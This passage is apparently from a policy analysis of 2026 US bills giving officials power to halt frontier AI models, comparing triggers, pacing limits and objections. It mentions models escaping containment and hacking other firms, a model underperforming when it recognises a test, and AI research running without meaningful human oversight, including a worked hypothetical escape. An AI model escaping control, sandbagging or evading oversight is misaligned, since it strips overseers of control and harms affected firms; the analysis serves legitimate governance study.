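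A limit on the rate of growth also leaves the total uncapped. If a company could double its training compute every year, it would be using 32 times as much after five years. Whether that is slow enough depends on how quickly safety research advances, and CAISI would need a way to tighten the limit when the research fell behind.

Hashim and colleagues say the wording on human oversight could in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development. This looks right, because if CAISI required a qualified person to approve every large experiment and every change to a model's training, a company that let AI systems run the whole process would be breaking the law.

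Research that is almost fully automated is harder to stop. If AI agents propose 480 changes in an eight-hour day and one employee approves them all, the employee has a minute for each, which is hardly enough to understand a change to a training algorithm. The word "meaningful" gives CAISI grounds to object, but CAISI would have to define it in a way an evaluator could check. It might limit how many decisions one person could approve, or pick approvals at random and ask the employee to explain them. A limit on the growth of capabilities or inputs would still apply to a company that satisfied the oversight rule only on paper, because it covers research done by either people or machines.

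### The 18-month wait

The Secretary could issue halting orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. A company that produced a new generation of models every six months would finish three in that time, or four if each generation took 20% less time than the one before. Hashim and colleagues regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem.

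During those 18 months, the Secretary would have the emergency power without the embedded evaluators, who would be the best source of warnings. Officials would have to rely on voluntary testing, incident reports under state laws, whistleblowers and the press, each of which has been slow or patchy.

Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would have to compete with the companies for evaluators, and a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before making it binding. But evaluators can learn a lot about a model before anyone has agreed on a pass mark. Congress could give them access to the companies within about 90 days and leave the standards for later.

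Companies can act much faster when they write the rule themselves. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic can drop its 14-day limit as quickly as it adopted it. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

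### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Sanders unveiled his bill on 23 September 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The ban would not expire on its own, but a later Congress could repeal it. In an open letter of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had instead called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it.

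How much such a law forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence. If the word has its usual meaning of AI far beyond human ability, a ban might not affect any company's products for some time. A ban with a broader definition, like the one in S. 2938, could soon apply to models that companies were already preparing to sell. That definition requires only human-level ability in most fields, along with autonomy and a potential for self-modification. A developer might argue that its model matched people in only 45% of fields, which is not "most", and a court would then have to decide what counted as a field.

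Any ban of this kind also has a timing problem, because officials cannot test a system until it exists, and by then somebody has already built what the law forbids. If the supporters' fears are justified, a fine or prison sentence would then do little good. An effective ban therefore has to stop earlier steps, such as training runs above a certain size, automated AI research or the attempt to build superintelligence.

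Banning the attempt is more practical than it may sound, because companies are open about their aims. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Hashim and colleagues quote a call for new standards from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that includes the words "As we approach superintelligence". A prosecutor could use these statements as evidence in the first case, but companies would then describe the same work as building a research assistant. Internal documents and the design of training runs would be better evidence, and the government would need inspectors with access to them.

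A new department could supply those inspectors. Its Secretary would report directly to the President and would not have to share a department with officials who promote exports. Congress made a similar separation in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the President can dismiss a Cabinet Secretary at any time, so the department would not be independent of the White House. A new department is also slow to build. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but it took in 22 existing agencies and their staff, and the government has far fewer AI specialists to transfer.

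In December 2025 Sanders also called for a national moratorium on building new data centres, which would slow the growth of capabilities by limiting the supply of computing power. A moratorium is easy to check, because the construction of a large data centre is hard to hide, but it does not affect the chips already in use. A company that used 20% of its computing power for research and 51% to serve customers could more than triple the share for research, to 71%, by turning customers away. Few companies would give up that much revenue, though one that believed it was close to superintelligence might.

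### Whether anyone can measure growth

Critics can object that both proposals depend on measuring something that nobody knows how to measure. The problem goes deeper than poor tests. Even perfectly accurate scores do not determine how fast a capability is growing, as in this invented example of a model that takes the same exam in three successive years:

| Year | Score | Points gained | Wrong answers | Odds of a correct answer |
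|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 25%, down by half | 3 to 1, tripled |
| 3 | 90% | 15 | 10%, down by 60% | 9 to 1, tripled |

Growth slowed when measured in points, sped up when measured in errors, and stayed the same when measured in odds. A limit of 20 points a year would have forbidden the first advance and allowed the second, although the second may have mattered more to someone who needed reliable answers. Companies could also train a model to do worse on the chosen test, and a model that recognised the test might underperform without such training.

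Some measures avoid part of this problem. The research group METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. Going from two hours to four is clearly a doubling, so a law could at least state a limit in these units. But evaluators need many long tasks to measure a strong model, and results on software tasks may reveal little about a model's ability in biology.

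The SAFE AI Act's reference to "inputs" could avoid the problem, because a company can count the chips it uses. An early example of this approach is the forum post *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). It measures a model's "effective training footprint", the total operations used in training since the model started from random numbers. A fine-tuned model inherits the footprint of the model it came from, so a developer can't reset the count by dividing the work into stages. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the footprint is multiplied by about 1.58 each year, and a company that started at 10^26 operations would reach 10^27 after five years.

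Better methods can defeat this kind of limit. If one operation achieved as much as three had a year earlier, a company that obeyed the 1.58 limit would still gain the equivalent of nearly five times the compute. Many existing rules focus on the first long training run, but companies can also make progress outside it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) identifies this focus as a key weakness of current regulation and discusses how rules might adapt if growth came from other kinds of development.

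Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, is that if training runs grow no faster than the world's stock of computing power, a large reserve remains that somebody could use to rush ahead. Slower growth makes the reserve larger. If the stock doubled every year while the largest run grew by a factor of 1.58, after five years the stock would be 32 times its original size and the run only about ten times. A developer that then ignored the limit, or was free of it because Congress had repealed the law, could jump further ahead than at the start. CAISI might reduce this risk by raising the limit gradually, but could not eliminate the risk without controlling the supply of chips.

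Limiting the compute that companies use for research may work better, because developers need experiments to discover more efficient methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. Each company would log the chip-hours, user, model and purpose of every computing job in a database, classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, a cut of about 70%.

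Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. A regulator could therefore enforce a large cut but not a small one, such as from 22% to 20%. The classification would also remain open to dispute. For example, work that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes the agent more useful for research.

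A waiting period needs less measurement than any of these, and Dean and Larsen think a version of their logs could verify it. If a company had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, it could complete at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, even if the research took no time. With Anthropic's 14 days, the maximum would be 26. The wait does not limit how much a model improves in one round, and the company could keep using the previous model during the wait. Officials would also have to decide when an update counts as a new model, though that is easier than determining how capable the model is.

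Even companies that favour pacing have found it hard to turn into law. Anthropic left it out of the bill it circulated in the autumn. In October, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said such ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei published his principles for legislation about six weeks later.

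The objection is therefore strong against a numerical limit on capabilities but much weaker against limits on research compute, waiting periods and rules on human oversight. The SAFE AI Act seems to let CAISI use these more measurable limits, though a waiting period might need clearer wording. Uncertainty also counts against the companies to some extent, because a developer cannot show that its pace is safe if nobody can measure how fast capabilities are growing.

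Sanders's ban has less room for error. A growth limit that is wrong by a factor of two still slows a company down, and CAISI can correct it the following year. A ban on superintelligence has to stop development before a point that nobody can locate in advance. To be safe, officials would have to set the limit well below that point, which would also forbid some useful and controllable systems. Supporters may accept that loss because a limit set too high could not be corrected after a superintelligence had been built.

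## The case against a federal halt power

Opponents developed much of their case in 2024 against California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and the federal bills have revived the arguments. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). CSIS says the federal government worries that overregulation will chill AI development. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the Washington Examiner reported. That draft apparently contained no emergency power, so they must have opposed it for other reasons.

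Neil Chilson's criticism of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act was largely about how officials might abuse their powers. Six other objections would apply even if every official acted in good faith.

### Competition with China

The first of them has three premises:

1. A US order binds American companies but not Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers go on working while American officials hold a model back.
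3. The country with the most capable AI gains a large economic and military advantage.

If all three are true, each halt shifts that advantage towards China. A halt may also fail to reduce the danger, because a Chinese developer could produce a model with the same abilities a few months later. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047 argued its technical requirements and fines would stifle the country's innovation and global competitiveness. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

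How much a halt would shorten the American lead over China depends on what it covers. Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would use up a quarter of that lead, but only if no other American company was close behind. If the Secretary made the order final and renewed it once, it could last 225 days, which is longer than the lead. A refusal under S. 5616 would shorten the lead less, because the company could keep using the model to build the next one. A law that made every American company work at half speed for a year would use up all six months. The objection is serious against a growth limit or a ban that China has not matched, and fairly weak against a short order aimed at one model.

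Supporters also dispute the third premise, because a model its developer can't control is not much of an advantage. They don't see themselves as opponents of progress. Nathaniel Moran said of his own bill, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that American open-weight models have strategic value because businesses and researchers around the world may adopt them as standards. Defenders of these models argue that a company that feared a federal order might keep its weights private, and those users would then build on Chinese models. This is a real drawback, but its size depends on how many models officials would stop. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,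 a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew, which fits an emergency power better than a licensing requirement.

### Whether officials can judge a model in time

An official who halts a model before it does harm has to predict what it would do, and the methods for that are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June, that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist either. If nobody can reliably tell dangerous models from harmless ones, officials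 will block the wrong models or act too late.

The problem of false alarms is worse if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A licensing office that tested all 100 would, on average, block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so about 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. An official with an emergency power looks only at models that have already given cause for alarm. If half of those are dangerous, only 10% of the models flagged by the same test would be harmless.

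The licensing office might be worthwhile despite its mistakes. If each wrongful delay cost $200 million, the 9.8 delays would cost about $2 billion. If each dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, blocking 1.8 of them would avert an expected $9 billion in damage. If the chance were 1%, the expected benefit would be $1.8 billion, slightly less than the cost of the delays.

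Much of the disagreement is about that probability. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in 2024 that other state AI bills had "a firmer evidentiary basis than SB 1047". The technology journalist Casey Newton, who quoted her, added that the models of the day had shown no risk of catastrophic harm. The break-ins of summer 2026 make that claim harder to defend. Still, none of the incidents disclosed so far appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to a Politico report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

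The best reply is that without a halt power, the developer makes the judgement on the same uncertain evidence, and it earns money from a release. A mistaken halt can also be easier to undo than a mistaken release, because officials can lift an order against a hosted model after a few weeks, but nobody can recall published weights.

### Lawsuits and existing law

Many opponents would rely on the courts. They argue that liability for harm gives companies a reason to be careful without officials telling them how. A regulator would have to guess at harm that a court can assess after it has happened. The law on negligence and computer crime already applies to AI. If they are right, a halt power would add delay but little safety.

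Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2024, when it asked California's legislators to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions in advance. Dean Ball, who called S. 2938 a "veto point", has drafted a statute that would impose transparency duties on only the largest developers. It would leave general state laws in force, including consumer protection, contract and criminal law.

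Damages come too late to stop an ongoing attack, and no company can pay out more than it is worth. A victim could seek an injunction, a court order to stop, but would first have to find out whose model was responsible. Existing law has already produced a halt, through the export controls of June 2026. Anyone who prefers existing law to the FRONTIER Act therefore accepts a power to halt models without that bill's deadlines and hearing, unless they would also restrict the export controls.

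Anthropic has changed its position, and its 2026 framework says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks.

### Which models a compute threshold catches

Opponents argue that a law based on training compute will burden some developers of harmless models and miss some dangerous models below its threshold, because compute is only a proxy for danger.

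Anthropic partly accepts this in its framework. It expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. For now it proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual figure. A developer above that threshold would be covered only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

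A lower compute threshold would only delay the point at which capable models fall below it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. It would fall below Anthropic's threshold soon afterwards, and by then firms too small to meet the revenue or spending test might be able to train it.

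The reply is that a threshold only determines which developers the law covers, and officials still decide which models to stop. A pure emergency power does not affect a harmless model above the threshold unless an official wrongly finds it dangerous, whereas a licensing requirement delays every such model. Under either system, a threshold set too high leaves officials with no power over dangerous models below it. Congress could let the regulator lower the threshold, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act does not allow this.

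### Investment and candid reporting

A developer that might lose its main product overnight is a riskier investment, so investors will demand a higher return or invest elsewhere. According to Fortune, OpenAI claimed during the debate on SB 1047 that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Escaping a federal law would be harder, because companies would have to give up American customers.

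The expected cost of a rare, short halt is small. If a model earns $1 billion a year and has a 2% chance each year of a 90-day halt, the expected loss is about $5 million, or 0.5% of revenue. Investors may worry more about not knowing what would trigger an order. Bot Mutiny relays Politico's report that the June export controls, which officials settled in a rush of phone calls with Anthropic's executives, had made some in the industry worry that they could lose access to their technology at officials' whim. That supports the objection, but officials imposed those controls under existing law. A new statute with a stated trigger and an expiry date might reassure investors.

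A halt power could also make companies less candid, an objection that is harder to answer. Officials need companies to report incidents early, but each report could become evidence for a halt order. A company might therefore look less closely for problems, or describe a serious one as minor. Fines for failing to report help only when someone can discover the omission.

OpenAI's conduct in July is some evidence against this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office as well as to the public. It did so even though EU law allows the European Commission to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so silence would have been risky.

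Aviation offers a partial remedy. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported this way. Congress could similarly have reports of near misses go to a body with no halt power, while requiring companies to report an active danger directly to the official who can order a halt.

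The objections do not apply equally to every kind of halt power:

| Objection | Licence or testing bar | Emergency order | Growth limit or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps China | Partly, though internal use can often continue | Weakly, if the order is short and covers one model | Strongly, unless China accepts similar limits |
| Officials cannot judge the danger | Strongly, because they judge every covered model | Less often, but they must decide quickly | Strongly for limits on capabilities, less for limits on compute |
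| Liability is enough | Yes, for harm that a company could pay for | Hardly, once an attack is under way | Yes, unless the harm is irreversible |
| Compute thresholds catch the wrong models | Yes, if the line is too high or too low | Mainly if the line is too high | Yes, if the law relies on such a line |
| It discourages investment | Yes, through delay and refusal | Yes, through sudden loss of revenue | Yes, most of all for a permanent ban |
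| It discourages incident reports | Only if reports can cost a company its licence | Strongly | Weakly |

### Federal rules with little power to stop a model

Some proposals would set federal rules but give officials little or no power to halt models. Ball's transparency statute is one example. Another is the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed a single federal baseline "rooted in transparency and accountability standards", according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI's proposed framework relies on evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and what the Institute for Security and Technology calls a "procurement gate". Presumably, a company that did not meet its requirements could still sell its model to anyone except the government.

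This position avoids most of the objections to a halt. It also gives officials and customers better information, which officials would need in order to use a halt power well. Its weakness is that if a report reveals an urgent danger and the developer refuses to act, officials would have to improvise with other laws, as they did in June.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further in a bill that it circulated to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The 37-page text has an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it reflected the proposals in the June framework. In December Dario Amodei distanced himself somewhat from the text, saying that some congressional offices had asked for it, that he had not read it, and that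 his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and the court could suspend it for an initial 45 days. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

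Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that channels federal action through one procedure, but Anthropic's draft would also restrict the states. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He argues that it might therefore be harder to prevent a dangerous release under the draft than it is today.

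Hashim's other main criticism concerns the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The judge would already have to find an imminent risk, so this objection is a little unfair, but a judge who found one could still refuse the order, and the one-sided list makes a refusal more likely. The draft also does little to answer the objection that officials cannot judge a model's danger, because it moves the decision to a judge who probably knows less about AI than the department's testers.

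The department might not hear of the danger in time to ask for a halt. Outside evaluators would assess models every 180 days and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. A danger that arose just after an assessment could go unreported for about six months, unless the developer or someone else reported it. The evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned of this problem in its June framework and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

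The department could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress. That reliance on Congress fits poorly with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework. In it, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to greet another tree.

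Hashim does find improvements in the draft over the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on companies' security and ways to deal with containment failures and automated AI research. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, unlike the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the company wants a court to act quickly in an emergency but regards the power to halt a model as substantial and open to abuse. He accepted that the burden of proof must not be so heavy that the power goes unused in a real emergency. He also said that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is consistent with the ban on action by other agencies only if they can still act on other grounds.

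Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino wanted the new version to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Amodei published further proposals on 30 November, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

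Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so in practice the hazard stops before the employer can argue against the order. He wants the same for AI, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

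Anthropic's June framework includes an option close to this. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A developer would lose some revenue if the agency was wrong, but the model would be offline while the court decided. The draft would have been much stronger with that option.

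## What would trigger a halt: one case under each bill

A hypothetical case shows how much the bills differ. A developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and only the developer's staff use it. Over the past three years the developer has taken in $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI. During a test, the model gets out of its isolated environment and breaks into another firm's systems, causing $20 million in damage but injuring nobody.

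This company is small by frontier standards, but not a start-up. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $417 million. The company's revenue is about $183,000 a day.

For each bill, the table assumes that the developer trained the model after the bill took full effect. The last three columns describe each halt power in general, even where nobody could use it in this case. "Unclear" marks points that can't be determined from published accounts of the bill.

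| Bill | Does it cover the model? | Incident report due | Could anyone order a halt here? | Finding needed | How long it lasts | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model act | Yes | Unclear | Yes | An emergency, such as an imminent major security risk | 2 months, or 6 with the President's approval; up to a year if the President declares it | 10 to 25 years in prison |
| S. 5616 | Probably not | None | No | Insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risk, after a review before release | Until a new review or appeal succeeds | Up to 10 years in prison |
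| S. 2938 | Probably | None, unless the Energy Secretary asks | No | Failure to cooperate with testing | Until the developer cooperates | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model yes, the company no | None (15 days for companies it covers) | No | A covered incident has occurred | No end date | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July text) | Yes, in the middle tier | 72 hours | Only if a far larger harm is foreseeable | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
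| MONITOR Act | Not before release | Unclear | Apparently not | Refusal of approval | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably | Unclear | Probably, if officials act quickly | Serious and immediate danger | Unclear | Civil penalties, amount unclear |

### Why four of the bills would not stop it

Most surprisingly, the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover this case, even though the case closely resembles the OpenAI break-in that the bill's sponsors cite. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* describes a power to shut down or restrict "risky" models. This model is risky, and its training cost is four times the bill's threshold. But the company falls outside the bill for two separate reasons: it does not offer the model to anyone else, and it earns far less than $500 million a year.

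Even a company that met both conditions could argue that the escape was part of a test, which the bill exempts. The $20 million in damage is a fifth of the bill's $100 million threshold for economic harm, but a loss-of-control scenario counts as an incident even if it causes none.

The Homeland Security Secretary could close some of these gaps when updating the bill's definitions each year. The House text requires the Secretary to consider the need to cover firms whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity. A developer whose model breaks into other companies fits that description well. The Secretary could also subpoena logs and testimony, and the bill does not expressly limit subpoenas to the companies it covers. But a new rule would probably come too late for this escape and could not remove the exemption for tests.

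S. 5616 probably does not apply, because users in the United States have no access to the model. If a court counted the company's staff as users, the developer would have to follow federal red-teaming standards. The U.S. Senate text limits these standards to weapons and cyber risks but applies them during training, so they could include rules on containing a model that can hack. The escape might then be evidence of a violation, for which the Under Secretary would have to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. Nobody could use the bill's veto, though, because a review begins only when a developer wants to release a model. The bill also does not require incident reports.

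S. 2938 comes closer. Its definition of a developer requires a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and courts would probably count a model that helps a company build products for a national market. The escape clearly fits the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a system operating beyond the scope that people intended, but the developer would not have to report it unprompted.

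The Energy Secretary might be able to create such a duty. Developers must provide information that the testing programme needs "on request", so the Secretary could send every developer a standing request to report any escape within a day. A company that ignored it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, more than five times this developer's daily revenue. The government would then learn of an escape quickly, but the bill would still give it no power to stop a cooperative company from using the model.

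Under the MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, but this company isn't asking to release one. The escape would presumably count against the company if it later applied for approval. Until then, the licensing requirement would not stop its staff from switching the model back on.

### Two bills that probably would

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act, the company would already have needed permits to train the model and keep its weights. Protection against escape is one of the criteria for the training permit, so the incident would give officials reason to doubt what the company had told them. In an emergency, the administrator could suspend its permits without showing a minimum level of damage. But the broadest emergency clause requires an imminent risk, and the company could argue that none remained once it had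 switched the model off.

Timing matters under the SAFE AI Act too. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A model still inside another firm's systems would surely qualify. A week later, with the model offline, the Commerce Secretary would have to argue that the danger would return as soon as the company restarted it. That argument would be reasonable if nobody yet knew how the model got out, but weak if the company had found and closed the gap.

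The victim could also claim its $20 million from the developer under the bill's liability rule. That is less than 1% of what the company spent on AI over the three years, so the prospect of paying it would probably not have been enough alone to change the company's plans.

### The FRONTIER Act step by step

The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers the model because it exceeds 10^26 operations and the company uses it in commerce. The company is in the middle tier, "large frontier developer", because it has more than $50 million in revenue and more than $1 billion in AI spending. To reach the top tier, it would need more than 25 times its current revenue and more than three times its AI spending.

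The company would have to report the escape. The House text lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The one based on harm does not apply, because the damage is far from catastrophic. Loss of control does apply. The bill does not define the term, but almost any definition would cover a model that escaped from a test and attacked a stranger. If the model had also copied its weights to an outside server, the theft-of-weights category would apply.

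The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If staff worked out at noon on 3 March what had happened, the report would be due by noon on 6 March and would have to state that the incident involved internal use. If the model had hacked into a hospital and put patients in imminent danger, the developer would also have had to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Hiding the incident could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

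*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. It adds that officials could see a lot under the bill but "still only act on large events". That is nearly right, but a halt depends on how large a future event could be, and the Secretary does not have to wait for it to happen.

To order a halt, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The model's conduct is the kind the bill covers, because the model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The scale is harder to establish, because nobody was hurt and the actual damage was $20 million, against the bill's threshold of $1 billion.

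The Secretary would therefore need evidence about what the model might do next. Suppose it got in through a flaw in a program that thousands of firms use. If it broke into 51 of them this way and did $20 million of damage to each, the total would be $1.02 billion, just over the threshold. The Secretary could then make a reasonable case for a halt, if 51 break-ins by one escaped model counted as a single incident. Destroyed data would count towards the total because the bill includes intangible property, but a fall in the victims' share prices would not. If the model had instead guessed one careless employee's password, the Secretary would have much weaker evidence that it could do the same to other firms.

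The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued a provisional order. It would presumably report that it had shut the model down and repaired the test environment. If that was true and the repair was good enough, the Secretary would have no grounds for an order, or would have to lift one already in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, this case would therefore most likely end in a report and a repair, with no halt. If the Secretary did issue an order and the company defied it, the maximum fine would be about 55 times the company's daily revenue.

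The Commerce Secretary also might not hear about the escape in time. This company is below the tier whose assessors must refer dangers, and the Under Secretary does not have to pass on its incident report. State attorneys general can opt in to receive such reports, so one of them might learn of the escape before the Secretary does.

Moving the company into the top tier would improve the warning system without changing the test for a halt. An assessor who expected another escape to cause $200 million in damage would have no catastrophic risk to refer.

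### Two changes to the facts

Two variants of the case test other parts of the bills. In one, the model is already on sale when it escapes. In the other, the model has begun to do the company's AI research with little human help, but it never escapes.

| Bill | Could officials stop a model already on sale after the same escape? | Could they stop internal use that automates AI research? |
|---|---|---|
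| 2024 model act | Yes | Yes, mainly through permits |
| S. 5616 | No, unless the developer broke the rules when releasing it | No |
| S. 2938 | Only if the developer refuses to cooperate | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not at this company's revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | If a far larger harm is foreseeable | Only with difficulty |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Apparently not |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably | Yes, once its main rules take effect |

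Once the model is on sale, S. 5616 would cover it, but the bill gives officials no way to reopen a completed review. The Attorney General could ask a court for relief if the developer had skipped the required evaluation, but not if it had followed the procedure and then lost control of the model.

The Kill Switch Act would still not apply, because the company earns too little. It would cover a larger company with $600 million in revenue from the model in the previous year. If that company's model escaped while doing ordinary work for a customer, the exemption for tests would not apply, and the Secretary could order a shutdown at once. But the bill does not treat a "technical defect" as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose off switch failed during the emergency might avoid a fine by repairing it four weeks later. This grace period makes sense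 for a minor reporting error but is far too generous for a shutdown mechanism.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a sale would make a catastrophic risk somewhat easier to show, since thousands of customers might give the model access to their own systems. The Secretary could respond with a narrow order, such as one that stopped the model from acting as an agent on the internet but let it keep answering questions. Under the MONITOR Act, the result would depend on whether the regulator could withdraw an approval, which is unclear.

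Automated AI research is harder for most of the bills to cover because nothing has gone wrong. The developer wants the model to do this work, so there is no loss of control or deception. S. 5616 covers only weapons and cyber risks. S. 2938 would have the Energy Secretary study the ability and report to Congress. The Kill Switch Act would require an incident.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers give officials a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes about 87 days on 100,000 H100 chips, so the company could train a successor of the same size between summaries.

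The bill's wording also offers a possible argument for a halt. A catastrophic risk exists if the use of "a frontier model" will contribute to a disaster "involving a frontier model", and these need not be the same model. The Secretary could argue that the research model was helping to build a successor that would escape control. But the risk would have to be foreseeable and material, which is very hard to prove about a model that does not exist yet. If the Secretary waited until the successor was running, there would be better evidence but much less time to act.

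Only the 2024 act and the SAFE AI Act deal with this variant directly. Under the 2024 act, each high-concern successor would need its own training permit. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could use its limits on growth and its rules on human oversight, but only after the 18-month wait. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely on the emergency power, and successful research alone would not clearly count as an immediate danger.

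### Harm, capability and official judgement

These results depend largely on what each bill requires before officials may act. A trigger can depend on harm that has already occurred, on what a model is able to do, or on an official's judgement of what it may do next. Supporters sometimes fail to distinguish between these. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the Kill Switch Act as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is a test of capability, but the bill's text requires that an incident has occurred.

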